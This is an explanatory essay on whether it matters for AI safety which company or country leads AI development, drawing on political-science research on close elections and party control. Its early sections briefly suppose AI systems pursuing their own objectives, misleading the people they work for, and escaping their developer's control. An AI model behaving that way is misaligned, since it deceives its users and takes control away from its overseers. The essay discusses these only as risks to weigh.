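# Does the identity of the leading AI developer change safety outcomes?

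## What would it mean for the leading developer's identity to matter?

A few dozen companies, nearly all in the United States or China, build artificial intelligence (AI) systems at or near the limit of current capability. The leading developer is the company or country with the most capable AI at a given time, on a stated measure. Many people in government and industry assume that who leads matters for safety, and some of them support the developer they trust most with money or policy. Others expect safety outcomes to be about the same whoever leads, because any leader would face much the same rivals and the same unsolved technical problems.

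### Competition and caution

Karnofsky (2021), in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, names two ways of thinking about AI that could automate scientific and technological progress. People who take the "competition" frame care most about who develops it first, because they expect the government of that developer's country to make many of the crucial decisions about the new technologies that follow, and the leading people and organisations to have unusual influence over those decisions. People who take the "caution" frame think that many of the worst outcomes come from anyone developing it too fast or too recklessly. Karnofsky ranks misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues its own objectives instead of helping people, as the worst outcome. The next worst is a scramble among countries or coalitions that already have very advanced technology and try to outpace one another, perhaps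 to the point of war.

The two frames lead people to want different and sometimes opposite things. Someone thinking about competition may want to speed up AI development in a less authoritarian country, or at a company whose managers seem wise. Someone thinking about caution mainly wants to avoid haste, and would rather build trust between the major powers and discourage investors from pouring money into AI research. The frames can overlap, as Karnofsky pointed out. A person worried mostly about caution might still want one country to hurry now, so that it gains a lead large enough to take its time later.

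How much weight each frame deserves depends partly on how hard alignment is, that is, the technical problem of building AI that does not end up with dangerous objectives of its own. If alignment is easy, whoever develops advanced AI first will probably get what they want from it, and it matters a great deal who they are. If it is very hard, a well-meaning leader in a hurry may fail just as an indifferent one would. Karnofsky cited an informal survey that went to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%. He gave serious weight to both frames but feared that people would overrate competition, in part because they tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are. (Karnofsky has since gone to work at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, a move he discusses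 in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.)

Official documents that frame AI as a competition between countries are easy to find. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), a working-group paper, opens with the claim that the United States and China are in a contest over AI that will shape the balance of power for decades.

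As of December 2026, the main contenders for the lead are three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. In the United States, xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build their own models. Chinese capability is spread over many more firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. On the capability index of the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model between 2023 and early 2026 came from the United States, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average. Which company is first depends on the measure. In late November, a ranking by users' votes, reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), had Google first and Anthropic's newest model seventh.

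### The question as a counterfactual

Anyone who holds that the leader's identity matters is making a claim about a counterfactual: what would have happened had a different developer led and all else been the same. Take two developers, A and B. Let R(A) stand for the safety outcome if A leads, measured as the amount of risk the world runs, and R(B) for the outcome if B leads. The effect of having A in front instead of B is then

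R(A) − R(B), with all else equal.

A negative number means that the world is safer with A ahead. If the number is close to zero, the leader's identity does not matter for safety, however different A and B are as companies. Only one of the two situations ever happens, so nobody can observe the difference directly. The difficulty is estimating what would have happened in the other.

The answer also depends on who B is. In *The Impact of Personality on Politics*, the political scientist Fred Greenstein (1967) suggested a rough test for how far a historical actor's contribution was uniquely personal, which is to imagine how other available actors would have performed in comparable circumstances. For AI, this means comparing the leading developer with others that could actually lead, not with an ideal developer, since any actual developer will usually look bad beside an ideal one. Greenstein added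 that, strictly, the actor's personal characteristics might be dispensable, not the actor. Similarly, some developer will lead in any case, and the question is whether it matters that the leader has these particular owners, managers and convictions.

This comparison is easily confused with one between a world that has a given developer and a world that doesn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes founding the company in the belief that the world would face less danger from AI with Anthropic in it than without. Removing a company from history is a bigger change than moving it from first place to third. Without Anthropic, its researchers and investors would have gone elsewhere, and the field might have moved at a different speed. If Anthropic trailed, it would still publish safety research and compete for staff. Amodei thinks it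 could also influence its rivals from behind, though less powerfully. So Anthropic's existence could matter a good deal for safety while its rank mattered little, or the other way round.

"All else equal" is the hard part of the definition, because other things tend to change along with the leader. One is the size of the lead over the next developer, measured in capability or months. A company two weeks ahead may lose first place by delaying a release, a much smaller risk for a company eight months ahead. If A would lead by a wide margin and B by a narrow one, some of the difference between R(A) and R(B) comes from the margin, and B might have behaved just as well with A's lead. Developers also differ in money, computing power, staff and the laws they face, since one government may require risk assessments that another does not. Political scientists call this a bundled treatment, meaning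 that several traits change together and nobody can credit the effect to any one of them.

Being first also has effects that don't depend on which company is first. Amodei writes that a leading company can pull others towards its practices more strongly, and that being ahead accelerates the field. If he is right, both would be true of any careful company in the lead, so they are little evidence about Anthropic in particular.

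Comparing leaders under equal circumstances raises two complications. First, when the developers are countries, the comparison should include their legal settings, because laws and political institutions are a large part of what distinguishes the United States from China as a leader. Second, the size of a lead can depend on the leader's character. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead to make choices in line with its mission. A careful leader may therefore soon have a smaller lead, and a comparison that held the lead fixed throughout would leave this out. A reasonable solution is to hold circumstances equal at the moment when one developer or the other takes the lead, and to count whatever follows as part of the effect of the leader's identity.

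### Practice, behaviour and harm

"Safety" can refer to several things, and the leader's identity may affect only some of them. Safety practice is what a developer does to reduce risk, such as testing its models, adding safeguards, protecting the models from theft or delaying a release. Model behaviour is what the systems do in use, for example whether they help a user plan a cyberattack or mislead the person they are working for. Harm is the damage people suffer. The most extreme harm is catastrophe, which may be unlikely in any given year but is the main concern for many people in this debate. The safety outcome is the combination of behaviour, harm and the chance of catastrophe.

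Better safety practices do not necessarily make models behave better. A developer may test for longer than its rivals and find nothing more, or find a fault that it does not know how to repair. Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well anyone can look inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. The leader's identity affects this risk only if developers differ in these respects and the training and inspection work. If alignment is as hard as the most pessimistic respondents to the survey believed, doubling the effort might change the models' behaviour very little.

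Better behaviour in the leader's models also doesn't always mean less harm, since somebody who wants to misuse AI can use another developer's. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were on average only four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports a more recent case, in which a Chinese open-weight model took 93 days to match a level previously associated with a closed American one, though it still trails the top closed models. With gaps of that size, a leader whose models refuse to help with an attack delays the attacker by a few months, unless the other developers build in the same refusals. That delay may be worth having, because defenders with the leader's model could use the time to repair weaknesses, and Amodei argues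 that well-directed AI systems are among the best tools for defence against careless or malicious ones.

The leader's identity probably matters more for some harms than for others. If the danger is that a developer loses control of its own most advanced system, the leader faces it first, and its practices directly affect the risk. In *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), the economist Jason Furman says that having the very best model is really important for cybersecurity and espionage, where second best may not work, but that most users can increasingly get by with much less. If he is right, the leader's identity could greatly affect the chance of a serious cyberattack but have little effect on, for example, the quality of the health advice that ordinary chatbots give.

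The evidence also gets thinner as we move from practices to incidents to catastrophes. Outsiders can read a developer's published policies and test its models. They can count incidents, with some delay and many gaps. The kind of catastrophe that worries people most has never happened, so anyone who argues from a difference in practice to a difference in catastrophic risk has to rely on reasoning for the steps in between.

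### The leader, its rivals and governments

A leader can change the risk through its own conduct, through the way its rivals respond, and through what governments do because of it. The total effect is the sum:

R(A) − R(B) = change in the leader's own risk + change in the risk from rivals + change due to governments.

Amodei claims that Anthropic promotes safety through its own models and through its influence on other companies and governments. The company aimed to start what he calls a race to the top, in which its safety practices lead others to match them. For example, he says that when candidates join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and limits on the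 speed of development, and notes that a White House accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to one Anthropic had already committed to. This is an interested party's account of its own influence, and it does not establish what rivals or the White House would have done anyway. But it does show why comparing only the leader's own models could miss much of the effect. Greenstein made the related point that a politician's skill may change the environment, so anyone who takes the environment as given underestimates the politician.

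Rivals can also respond in ways that increase risk. Suppose, using invented numbers that are not estimates, that AI poses 100 units of risk to the world. The leader causes 40 of them and all other developers cause 60, and a more careful leader would cut its 40 units to 20.

| How rivals respond to the more careful leader | Leader's risk | Rivals' risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do not react | 20 | 60 | 80 |
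| They cut their own risk by 10% | 20 | 54 | 74 |
| They raise their own risk by 30% | 20 | 78 | 98 |

Rivals might cut their risk because they copy the leader's methods or fear losing staff to it. They might instead raise their risk by skipping tests to overtake a leader that has slowed down. An increase of a third would cancel the 20 units of risk that the leader removed, and a larger one would mean that the careful leader had made the world less safe. The leader's example could also help to pass a law that applies to every developer. If rivals did not react to the leader but the law cut all the remaining risk by a quarter, the total would fall from 80 units to 60.

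A lot depends on the figure of 40. If the leader caused 90 of the 100 units, perhaps because the first developer to build a dangerous system is by far the most likely to lose control of one, halving its share would save 45 units, and rivals would have to multiply their own risk by five and a half to cancel the gain. If the leader caused only 10, a rise of less than 6% among its rivals would be enough. Two people could agree on how careful each company is and still disagree about whether it matters who leads, simply because they have different shares in mind. (Adding up units like this is a simplification in any case. One developer's catastrophe could make the rest of the sum irrelevant.)

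### Structure and agency

Social scientists have long argued over similar questions about presidents and generals. One position, structural determinism, holds that competition, technology and institutions fix the outcome whoever leads. A determinist expects A and B to behave alike once they are in front, or expects rivals to undo any remaining difference. In a 2001 article in *International Security*, Byman and Pollack disputed the equivalent view of statesmen, which holds that the international system, domestic politics and institutional dynamics leave individual leaders little influence.

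Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, brought the idea of structure into the discussion of AI risk. People who think about accidents and misuse usually look for the person or system at fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted them to also consider how the technology changes everyone's situation, for instance by creating a trade-off between safety and performance or making competition seem more winner-take-all. One can accept this without believing that structure alone determines outcomes, since a pressure that pushes every developer the same way may still move some further than others.

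Agency is the capacity of a particular developer or person to change an outcome by choosing differently. Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and rejects the idea that the chance of disaster is fixed, as in a throw of dice. Since he includes societies, someone can believe firmly in agency without thinking that the leading company has most of it.

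An intermediate view is that the leader's identity matters in some circumstances and not in others. According to the political science site Good Authority, Greenstein thought the question was when leaders matter. They are interchangeable in routine decisions, and in an extreme emergency the right course may be so obvious that anyone would take it, so personal differences show mainly in the cases between. Joseph Nye, in The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?*, argues that structural forces would probably have made the United States the dominant power of the twentieth century in some form whoever was president, but that presidents strongly affected when that happened and what kind of dominance it was. A parallel view of AI would be that competition makes very capable systems more or less certain to arrive, while the leading developer affects how soon they come and how well anyone has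 tested them by then.

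## How do close elections reveal whether the party in power matters?

Political parties raise the same counterfactual problem as AI developers. Political scientists have thousands of elections to study, but simply comparing places run by different parties doesn't show how much the party matters. Suppose that cities with Democratic mayors spend more per resident than cities with Republican ones. The two groups of cities probably also differ in size, income and what their residents want from government. A city whose voters like public spending is more likely to elect a Democrat, and it might have pushed a Republican mayor to spend more as well. The differences that lead places to choose different parties may also produce the different results, which is known as the selection problem.

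Researchers can adjust for differences between cities such as income, but voters' preferences are hard to measure. Close elections help with this problem because a city where the Democrat won by 100 votes is probably much like one where the Democrat lost by 100 votes, except that it gets a Democratic mayor instead of a Republican one.

### From a near-tie to an estimate

Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced the method in 1960 to measure how a scholarship affected students. They compared those whose exam scores just qualified them for it with those who narrowly missed it.

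The exam score in that study is the running variable, which determines who gets the treatment depending on which side of the cutoff it falls. In a study of elections, the running variable is usually party A's margin, its share of the vote minus that of its strongest opponent, party B. The cutoff is zero, so party A takes office if its margin is positive and party B does if it is negative. The researcher plots some later outcome, such as spending, against the margin and fits a separate line to the points on each side of zero. The gap between the two lines at zero is the estimated effect of electing A instead of B.

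In symbols, let V be party A's margin in a district and Y the outcome. Write E[Y | V = v] for the average outcome among districts where A's margin is v. The effect is the difference between two limits:

effect = lim (v ↓ 0) E[Y | V = v] − lim (v ↑ 0) E[Y | V = v]

The first limit is the value that the average outcome approaches as A's winning margin shrinks to zero, and the second is the corresponding value for A's losing margin.

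The gap measures the effect of the party only if nothing else that matters jumps at a margin of zero. Places that A wins by 20 points can be richer or more urban than places it loses by 20 points, as long as these traits change gradually as the margin crosses zero. The places A barely lost then show what would have happened in the places it barely won if A had lost there too.

Here is an invented example, in which each column gives the average for a group of cities.

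| Party A's margin, in points | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | +2 | +4 | +6 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending per resident, in dollars | 420 | 440 | 460 | 480 | 540 | 560 | 580 | 600 |

Cities that elected A spend $570 on average and the others $450, but the estimated effect of electing A is only $20 of that $120 difference. Spending rises by $10 with every point of A's margin on both sides of the cutoff, presumably because voters who like A also like spending. The estimated effect is the gap between the two lines at a margin of zero, where the right-hand line reaches $520 and the left-hand line reaches $500. Comparing only the closest races would still overstate the effect, because the cities at +2 and −2 differ by $60, of which $40 comes from the slope.

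*Randomized experiments from non-random selection in U.S. House elections* (Lee, 2008) gives the standard justification for treating the winners and losers of near-ties as comparable. Candidates influence their vote, and the more experienced and ambitious ones win more often, but nobody controls the final count exactly. If chance plays some part in the count, and if each candidate's probability of getting a given vote share varies smoothly across the cutoff, then a candidate is as likely to finish just above the cutoff as just below it. Winning is therefore as good as random at the cutoff, and winners and losers there should be alike even in ways that no one has measured.

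The estimate mostly reflects close contests. Lee showed that it is an average over all districts, weighted by each one's chance of a near-tie. A district that always votes 80% Democratic contributes almost nothing, so we can't use the method to learn what a Republican would do there. A mayor who won by 100 votes may also govern more cautiously than one with a safe majority, so a party's effect could be larger in its strongholds than in close races.

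### Checking that near-ties are fair

Researchers can test for some of the ways the method could fail. They first count the cases on each side of the cutoff, since a pile-up on one side suggests that somebody could choose which side to land on. McCrary, who devised the usual form of this test, found that in the US House of Representatives, bills that barely pass are more common than bills that barely fail. Party leaders influence which bills come to a vote and can count their supporters beforehand, so a bill that passes by one vote isn't a fair comparison for one that fails by one.

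The second check is for balance, meaning that traits fixed before the election should not jump at the cutoff. The researcher repeats the procedure with an earlier trait in place of the outcome, such as spending in the year before the election in the invented example. The new mayor can't have changed that spending, so a jump would suggest that the two groups of cities already differed. Eggers, Fowler and colleagues (2015), in *On the Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design for Estimating Electoral Effects*, recommend testing the earlier value of the outcome in particular, and repeating the main estimate with wider and narrower definitions of a close race. They also warn that anyone who tests enough traits will find a few imbalances by chance, so the size of an imbalance matters as well as its statistical significance.

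A more direct check is possible where authorities break tied elections by lottery. De Magalhães, Hangartner and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust Regression Discontinuity Design Estimates from Close Elections?*, collected 463 such ties from local elections in Colombia and 1,351 from Finland, all between candidates on the same party's list. Because a lottery picks the winner at random, they could use its results to check regression discontinuity estimates for the same elections. The two methods broadly agreed on how winning affected whether candidates ran again. But the lotteries gave no sign in either country that winning helped candidates win the next election, while the usual straight-line fits showed a small but statistically significant advantage. The straight lines seemed to miss a bend in the Finnish data near the cutoff. A newer technique that corrects for this, used with a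 narrower range of margins, came closer to the lottery result. A small jump that appears only with straight lines therefore deserves some suspicion.

### The dispute over the US House

The most serious challenge to the method came from House races, the elections that had made it popular. Lee had estimated from the 1946 to 1998 races that winning a seat raises a party's chance of winning it next time by 40 to 45 percentage points, and had found that the winners and losers of close races were similar beforehand. In *Elections and the Regression Discontinuity Design*, Caughey and Sekhon (2011) rebuilt the data with many corrections, extended them to cover 1942 to 2008, and found that the winners and losers were not similar beforehand.

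Among 85 races with a margin below half a percentage point, the party that already held the seat won 59. Democrats had held 58% of the seats they barely won and only 19% of those they barely lost. This gap grew as the races got closer, from 12 percentage points among races within two points to 39 among races within half a point, when it should have shrunk. The winners also tended to have more money and experience. Even in races that the magazine *Congressional Quarterly* had rated tossups, two-thirds of the narrow winners had outspent their opponents. Recounts almost never overturned the first reported result, so Caughey and Sekhon suspected that campaigns' actions on or before election day were the cause.

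Earlier checks had missed the pattern. McCrary had looked for a pile-up in the Democrats' margin across all seats, where each party's advantage in the seats it held cancels out the other's. Lee had fitted a curve to elections of every margin, which made his check insensitive to what happened in elections decided by less than half a point. Caughey and Sekhon concluded that the true advantage of holding a seat could be a fraction of Lee's estimate, or nothing. They still thought that regression discontinuity rests on weaker assumptions than the alternatives, and they could find the fault only because the method makes testable predictions.

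Eggers and colleagues then looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They collected more than 40,000 races with margins under ten points, from 20 electoral settings in ten countries, including British local councils, Mexican mayors and the Indian parliament. In each setting they tested whether parties that narrowly won were more likely to have held the seat already. Only the postwar House showed the pattern consistently. None of the 96 tests on elections outside the United States showed a difference at the usual 5% significance level.

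Eggers and colleagues also doubted that campaigns could cause the pattern. An incumbent would have to predict the result to within about a quarter of a percentage point to make a special effort at 49.9% but not at 49.7%. In a survey before the 2012 elections, Democratic candidates and campaign workers misjudged their own vote by eight points on average. They therefore think the House result is probably a fluke. If 20 independent settings were tested and none had a real problem, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one would fail at the 5% level.

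That argument is weaker than it sounds. The probability of getting the House pattern by luck ranges from about 7% to less than one in a thousand, depending on how one runs the test. The chance that at least one of 20 settings would produce a one-in-a-thousand result by luck is only about 2%. Some of the reassuring settings are also small. The data on American mayors include just 51 races within one point, too few to rule out a moderate imbalance. Still, the data on British councils include over a thousand races that close and show no consistent sign of the problem. It seems reasonable to treat results from the postwar House with extra caution and to give other elections the benefit of the doubt if they pass their own checks.

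Some imbalances have an innocent explanation, which Snyder, Folke and Hirano (2015), in *Partisan Imbalance in Regression Discontinuity Studies Based on Electoral Thresholds*, worked out. Suppose that a district's vote is its normal level plus a random shock, and that small shocks are more common than large ones. Democrats normally get 60% in this district, and the shocks have a standard deviation of six points. A result of 51% requires a smaller shock than a result of 49%, so it happens more often. If d is the distance from 50% that counts as close, m the normal Democratic vote and s the standard deviation, the chance that the Democrat wins a close race is roughly

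1/2 + d(m − 50) / 4s²

This comes to 64% for results between 48% and 52%, and to 57% for results between 49% and 51%. Democratic districts supply more of the narrow Democratic wins even when nobody cheats or makes a special effort, so anything associated with being a Democratic district will look unbalanced.

Fitting lines on each side largely removes this bias, as it did in the invented example. Snyder and colleagues simulated elections in which holding a seat gave no advantage. Simply comparing winners and losers within five points of 50% produced a false advantage of about three percentage points, and fitting lines reduced it to zero. But Snyder and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation doesn't cover the postwar House. It predicts an imbalance that shrinks as races get closer, whereas Caughey and Sekhon found one that grows.

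### What comes with the winner

If an election study passes every check, the near-ties in it settled more or less at random whether the Democrat or the Republican took office. But the two candidates may differ in more than party. The Democrat may also be younger, less experienced or closer to the trade unions. The jump at the cutoff therefore measures the combined effect of party and any other differences that come with it.

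Part of the trouble is that politicians' traits tend to go together. Marshall (2022), in *Can Close Election Regression Discontinuity Designs Identify Effects of Winning Politician Characteristics?*, pointed out that looking only at close races also creates a relationship between traits, even if they are unrelated among candidates at large. If voters prefer one party, its candidates end up in a near-tie only when something else counts against them or they have bad luck. Marshall calls these offsetting differences between candidates compensating differentials.

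Some invented numbers show how this works. Party A's label is worth six points of margin. Candidates also differ in competence, and each point on a competence scale is worth one point of margin. Luck varies as much as competence does. In a tied race something must have cancelled A's six-point head start, and on average competence accounts for half of it and luck for the other half. A's narrow winners are therefore three points less competent than B's. Now suppose that A's policies raise the local employment rate by one percentage point, and that each point of a mayor's competence raises it by 0.2. The jump at the cutoff will be

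1 − (3 × 0.2) = 0.4

percentage points, less than half the effect of A's policies.

The error can also go the other way. If voters are biased against women, the women who reach a near-tie with men will tend to be more able than their opponents, and researchers may credit their good results to their sex. Adjusting for known differences does not solve this. A researcher could compare only candidates of equal experience, but in a tied race the candidate with the less popular trait must have some other advantage. The problem disappears only if voters don't care about the trait, or if the offsetting qualities have no effect on the outcome, and neither is likely when the outcome is something voters want. When Marshall reviewed 126 published studies of this type, only eight mentioned the issue even loosely. Of the 58 that compared parties, just five mentioned that candidates from different parties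 might differ in other respects.

Bertoli and Hazlett (2025), in *Seeing Like a District*, agree that the method cannot isolate a trait, but think that isolating one is usually the wrong aim. It is hard even to say what it would mean to turn a Republican winner into a Democrat and change nothing else about the person, because beliefs, donors and political allies are much of what being a Republican consists of. The paper suggests thinking instead about the district, which in a near-tie could have elected either of two actual people. The method estimates the average difference this choice made, and the bundle of traits that comes with each candidate is part of what people want to know about. In the example, 0.4 points is the correct estimate for electing A's candidates in close races, though it is wrong as an estimate of the effect of A's policies. The question of which AI developer leads is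 likewise about everything that comes with each developer.

Bertoli and Hazlett examined 28 studies published since 2020 in three leading journals and found that 17 described the same estimate in one place as the effect of a trait and in another as the effect of electing someone who has it. The distinction between these effects changes how to read a balance check. The share of races in which the Democratic candidate, win or lose, was the incumbent should not jump at the cutoff. The share in which the winner was the incumbent may well jump. That jump helps describe the bundle of traits that come with the winner's party, and doesn't mean that the method has failed.

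Researchers still dispute how useful an answer about bundles is. In a 2024 summary of the article, Marshall accepts that such an answer can help in choosing between bundles, such as when a party decides whether to recruit more university-educated candidates, but thinks it is much less useful for testing a theory about why education matters. The bundles in close races may also be unusual, since a candidate who overcomes an unpopular label isn't typical of candidates with that label. Bertoli and Hazlett grant that this limits how far a result applies beyond close races, though not its validity within them. Their reading seems enough for deciding whether it matters who wins, but it does not show which of the winner's traits made the difference, or whether a different politician from the same party would have done the same.

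Findings of no difference need the same care. If there is no jump at the cutoff, the two parties may govern alike, or their policies may have quite different effects that happen to be offset by other qualities of their narrow winners.

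## Does party control change policies, and does it change results?

The simplest model of party competition predicts that which party governs will affect neither policies nor results. Harold Hotelling sketched the idea in 1929 and Anthony Downs developed it in 1957 (Ferreira and Gyourko, *Do Political Parties Matter?*, 2007). Suppose that voters stand along a line from 0 on the far left to 100 on the far right, and that each votes for whichever of two parties is closer. The median voter, who has as many voters to the left as to the right, stands at 50. If the left-wing party takes position 40 and the right-wing party 70, everyone below 55 votes for the left, which wins. The right can win instead by moving to 55, since the dividing line then falls at 47.5. The left can respond by moving to 48. A party at any position other than 50 can be beaten in this way, so both end up at 50, offering the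 same policies.

The model is an exact form of structural determinism, because voters determine the policy whoever takes office. But it assumes that parties care only about winning and that voters believe the parties' promises. The economist Alberto Alesina pointed out in 1988 that a party with strong views can promise moderation before an election and abandon it afterwards. Voters who expect this will ignore the promise. It is credible only if the party cares enough about later elections to fear that voters will punish it for breaking its word. A party that moves to the centre may also lose passionate supporters with more extreme views. Few political scientists therefore expect parties to converge completely, and the useful question is how far apart they remain once in office.

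### Votes in Congress and laws in the states

Members of the US House barely converge at all. Lee, with Enrico Moretti and Matthew Butler, used close House elections to test this in 2004. Because narrow winners are much more likely than narrow losers to win the next election, Democrats are much stronger afterwards in the districts they barely won. If candidates adjust to voters, members of both parties should then vote further to the left in those districts. If they don't, later voting records should differ only because more of the seats have Democratic members:

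later gap in voting = (gap between the parties) × (rise in the Democrats' chance of winning) + (adjustment to voters)

The adjustment was almost zero. In Ferreira and Gyourko's summary, voters choose one party's policies but have little effect on what those policies are.

The gap between the parties is also large. *Incremental Democracy* (Caughey, Warshaw and Xu, 2017) found that presidents, House members and state representatives differ from otherwise similar politicians of the other party by one to four standard deviations in their positions on legislation. The House estimate comes from close elections and calls for caution because of the imbalances Caughey and Sekhon found in them, but other methods give very similar estimates.

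Votes don't always become laws, though. When Democrats won full control of Ohio in 1948, for the first time in ten years, they passed no major liberal policies in two years, and their governor proposed a budget cut. North Carolina's Republicans won full control in 2012 and soon cut unemployment insurance, repealed the estate tax and restricted abortion. To find out which case was more typical, Caughey and colleagues used data on nearly 150 policies, from welfare benefits to the death penalty, to score how liberal each state's policies were in every year from 1936 to 2014. One point on their scale is about one standard deviation among states. It corresponds to a difference of 14 percentage points in the share of two-option policies on which a state takes the liberal option. In 2010 that share was 17% in Mississippi and 77% in Massachusetts.

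Narrowly electing a Democratic governor raised a state's score by about 0.03 points in the first year, and the largest effect consistent with the data was about 0.07. The effect was close to zero until the 1970s and has been about 0.06 since 1980. Electing a narrow Democratic majority in the lower house raised the score by 0.05 after a year, but the gain was gone by the fourth year. Voters may have reacted by strengthening the other party, since a party that narrowly wins a legislature is less likely to control it later.

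A second analysis followed states over time, including those without close elections. Its estimates were somewhat smaller but also roughly doubled after 1991. In 2010, Democratic control of the governorship, the lower house and the upper house each raised the score by about 0.04 points a year. That is half a percent of policies, or about a quarter of one policy among the 45 with two options in that year's data. Switching all three from one party to the other moved the score by a tenth of the typical difference between two states.

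These effects on policy are nearly a hundred times smaller than the gap in politicians' positions, measured in standard deviations. Caughey and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is rough, because a politician can change position on everything at once, while most state laws stay in force until they are repealed. An average over so many policies can also hide a change that matters a great deal to the people it affects. If a state transforms its abortion law and leaves everything else alone, its score will hardly move. Even so, politicians who disagree about almost everything seem to leave most laws unchanged.

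### Why two studies of mayors disagree

In *Do Parties Matter for Economic Outcomes?*, Pettersson-Lidbom (2008) compared Swedish local governments on either side of the 50% cutoff for party control and found that left-wing governments spend and tax 2–3% more than right-wing ones.

The party of an American city's mayor at first seemed to make no difference to policies or results. Ferreira and Gyourko surveyed cities with more than 25,000 residents and collected data on 4,543 mayoral elections held between 1950 and 2005. Cities with Democratic mayors spent about 7% more per resident than otherwise similar cities with Republican mayors, and employed 8% more public workers. Among cities with close elections, these differences were smaller and not statistically significant. The mayor's party also had no significant effect on taxes, on the shares of spending that went to police, fire services and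 parks, or on rates of murder, robbery, burglary and larceny.

The results were similar in the last year of mayors' terms, which suggests that mayors didn't just need more time. They didn't seem to be politically weak either, since Democrats who barely won were 32 percentage points more likely to win the next election than Democrats who barely lost. Ferreira and Gyourko suggested that the explanation is where people choose to live. Residents of a city tend to want similar things from its government, and can move to a neighbouring town if they dislike what they get. Average neighbourhood income varies less than half as much within the median city as within the median congressional district.

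If this explanation is right, parties should matter more in cities with wide differences in income. The estimates are consistent with this, since Democratic mayors employed 12% more public workers in those cities and 4% fewer in the others. But each figure has a standard error of eight percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

De Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw reached the opposite conclusion about spending in *Mayoral Partisanship and the Size of Municipal Government* (2015), a draft of an article published the next year. The table compares the two studies.

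| | Ferreira and Gyourko | de Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 413, each with over 25,000 residents | 203, each with over 75,000 residents |
| Contests between a Democrat and a Republican | 1,993, from 1968 to 2004 | 980, from 1951 to 2012 |
| What they compared | Level of spending per resident | Change in spending over the two years after the election |
| Effect of electing a Democrat | 1% more | 6% more |
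| 95% confidence interval | 6% less to 7% more | 1% to 11% more |

(The first column uses straight-line fits. A curved fit gives an effect of 3% and a wider interval.)

The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. Some cities spend several times as much per resident as others for reasons unrelated to the last election, and this variation is noise in a comparison of spending levels. Subtracting each city's election-year spending removes most of that noise and makes a small effect easier to see.

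De Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw also concluded that small cities had produced the earlier study's null result. When they applied their own method to that study's elections in cities with over 75,000 people, Democratic mayors spent $168 more per resident than Republican mayors, with a confidence interval from $31 to $341. In the smaller cities, Democrats appeared to spend much less than Republicans, though the estimate was not statistically significant. Mayors of larger cities plausibly have more room to act, but neither study explains why Democrats in small cities would spend less than Republicans, so the small-city estimate looks more like noise.

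The two results are compatible, because an effect of 6% lies inside the earlier study's interval. Ferreira and Gyourko had shown only that any effect of the mayor's party on spending was probably no more than about 7%, not that there was no effect.

The later study shows that mayors get round tax limits by borrowing. Many states limit city taxes but often exempt debt payments. Per resident, Democratic mayors spent $111 more than Republicans, raised only $44 more in taxes, and added $252 more to the city's debt. The extra money went mainly to roads, housing and interest. Democratic mayors had no detectable effect on education or welfare, but more than half of the cities spent nothing on either, and most school boards are elected separately.

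In a 2011 study of cities with more than 170,000 people, Elisabeth Gerber and Daniel Hopkins found an effect only on police and fire services, which received a smaller share of spending if a Democrat narrowly won. Most American cities run these services themselves, so the finding would fit the idea that a mayor's party matters where the mayor has discretion. But the evidence is weak, because Gerber and Hopkins had 134 observations in their main analysis and tested many kinds of spending, so a few estimates were likely to look large by chance. De Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw did not find the same pattern in their larger dataset.

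### Income, schools and crime

Voters presumably care more about jobs, schools and safety than about the size of a budget. In *Noisy Retrospection*, Dynes and Holbein (2020) used data from 1960 to 2016 to look for effects of party control on 28 such outcomes in American states. When they compared the states directly, 69 of 112 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference by party control. States under full Democratic control had lower incomes, more unemployment and more murders.

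These differences almost disappeared when Dynes and Holbein compared each state with its own earlier trend. Using difference-in-differences, their main method, they tested whether an outcome departed from that trend after party control changed, beyond any change in other states that year. Four years after a change in control of the governorship or either house, 82 of 84 estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chance alone would produce about four exceptions. Full Democratic control, compared with full Republican control, had no significant effect on any of the 28 outcomes in any of the first four years.

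A null result is informative only if the study could have detected an effect large enough to matter. For changes in a single office or chamber, the typical estimate excluded effects larger than 6 or 7% of a standard deviation. If unemployment rates had a standard deviation of two percentage points (an invented figure), that would be little more than 0.1 points of unemployment. The estimates from close contests for control were less precise. Nearly all of them excluded an effect of 36% of a standard deviation, but that would be 0.7 points of unemployment in the same example, which many people would consider large. The stronger evidence for a null result therefore comes from the first method, which relies on its assumptions about trends being correct.

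*The partisanship of mayors has no detectable effect on police spending* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) is a more focused study of policing and crime in 398 cities with at least 75,000 people. It covers 3,254 mayoral elections from 1990 to 2021 and compares outcomes three years after the vote, using close elections and two versions of difference-in-differences. Mayors have some direct influence over policing because they appoint the police chief in most places. Republicans often promise to hire more officers.

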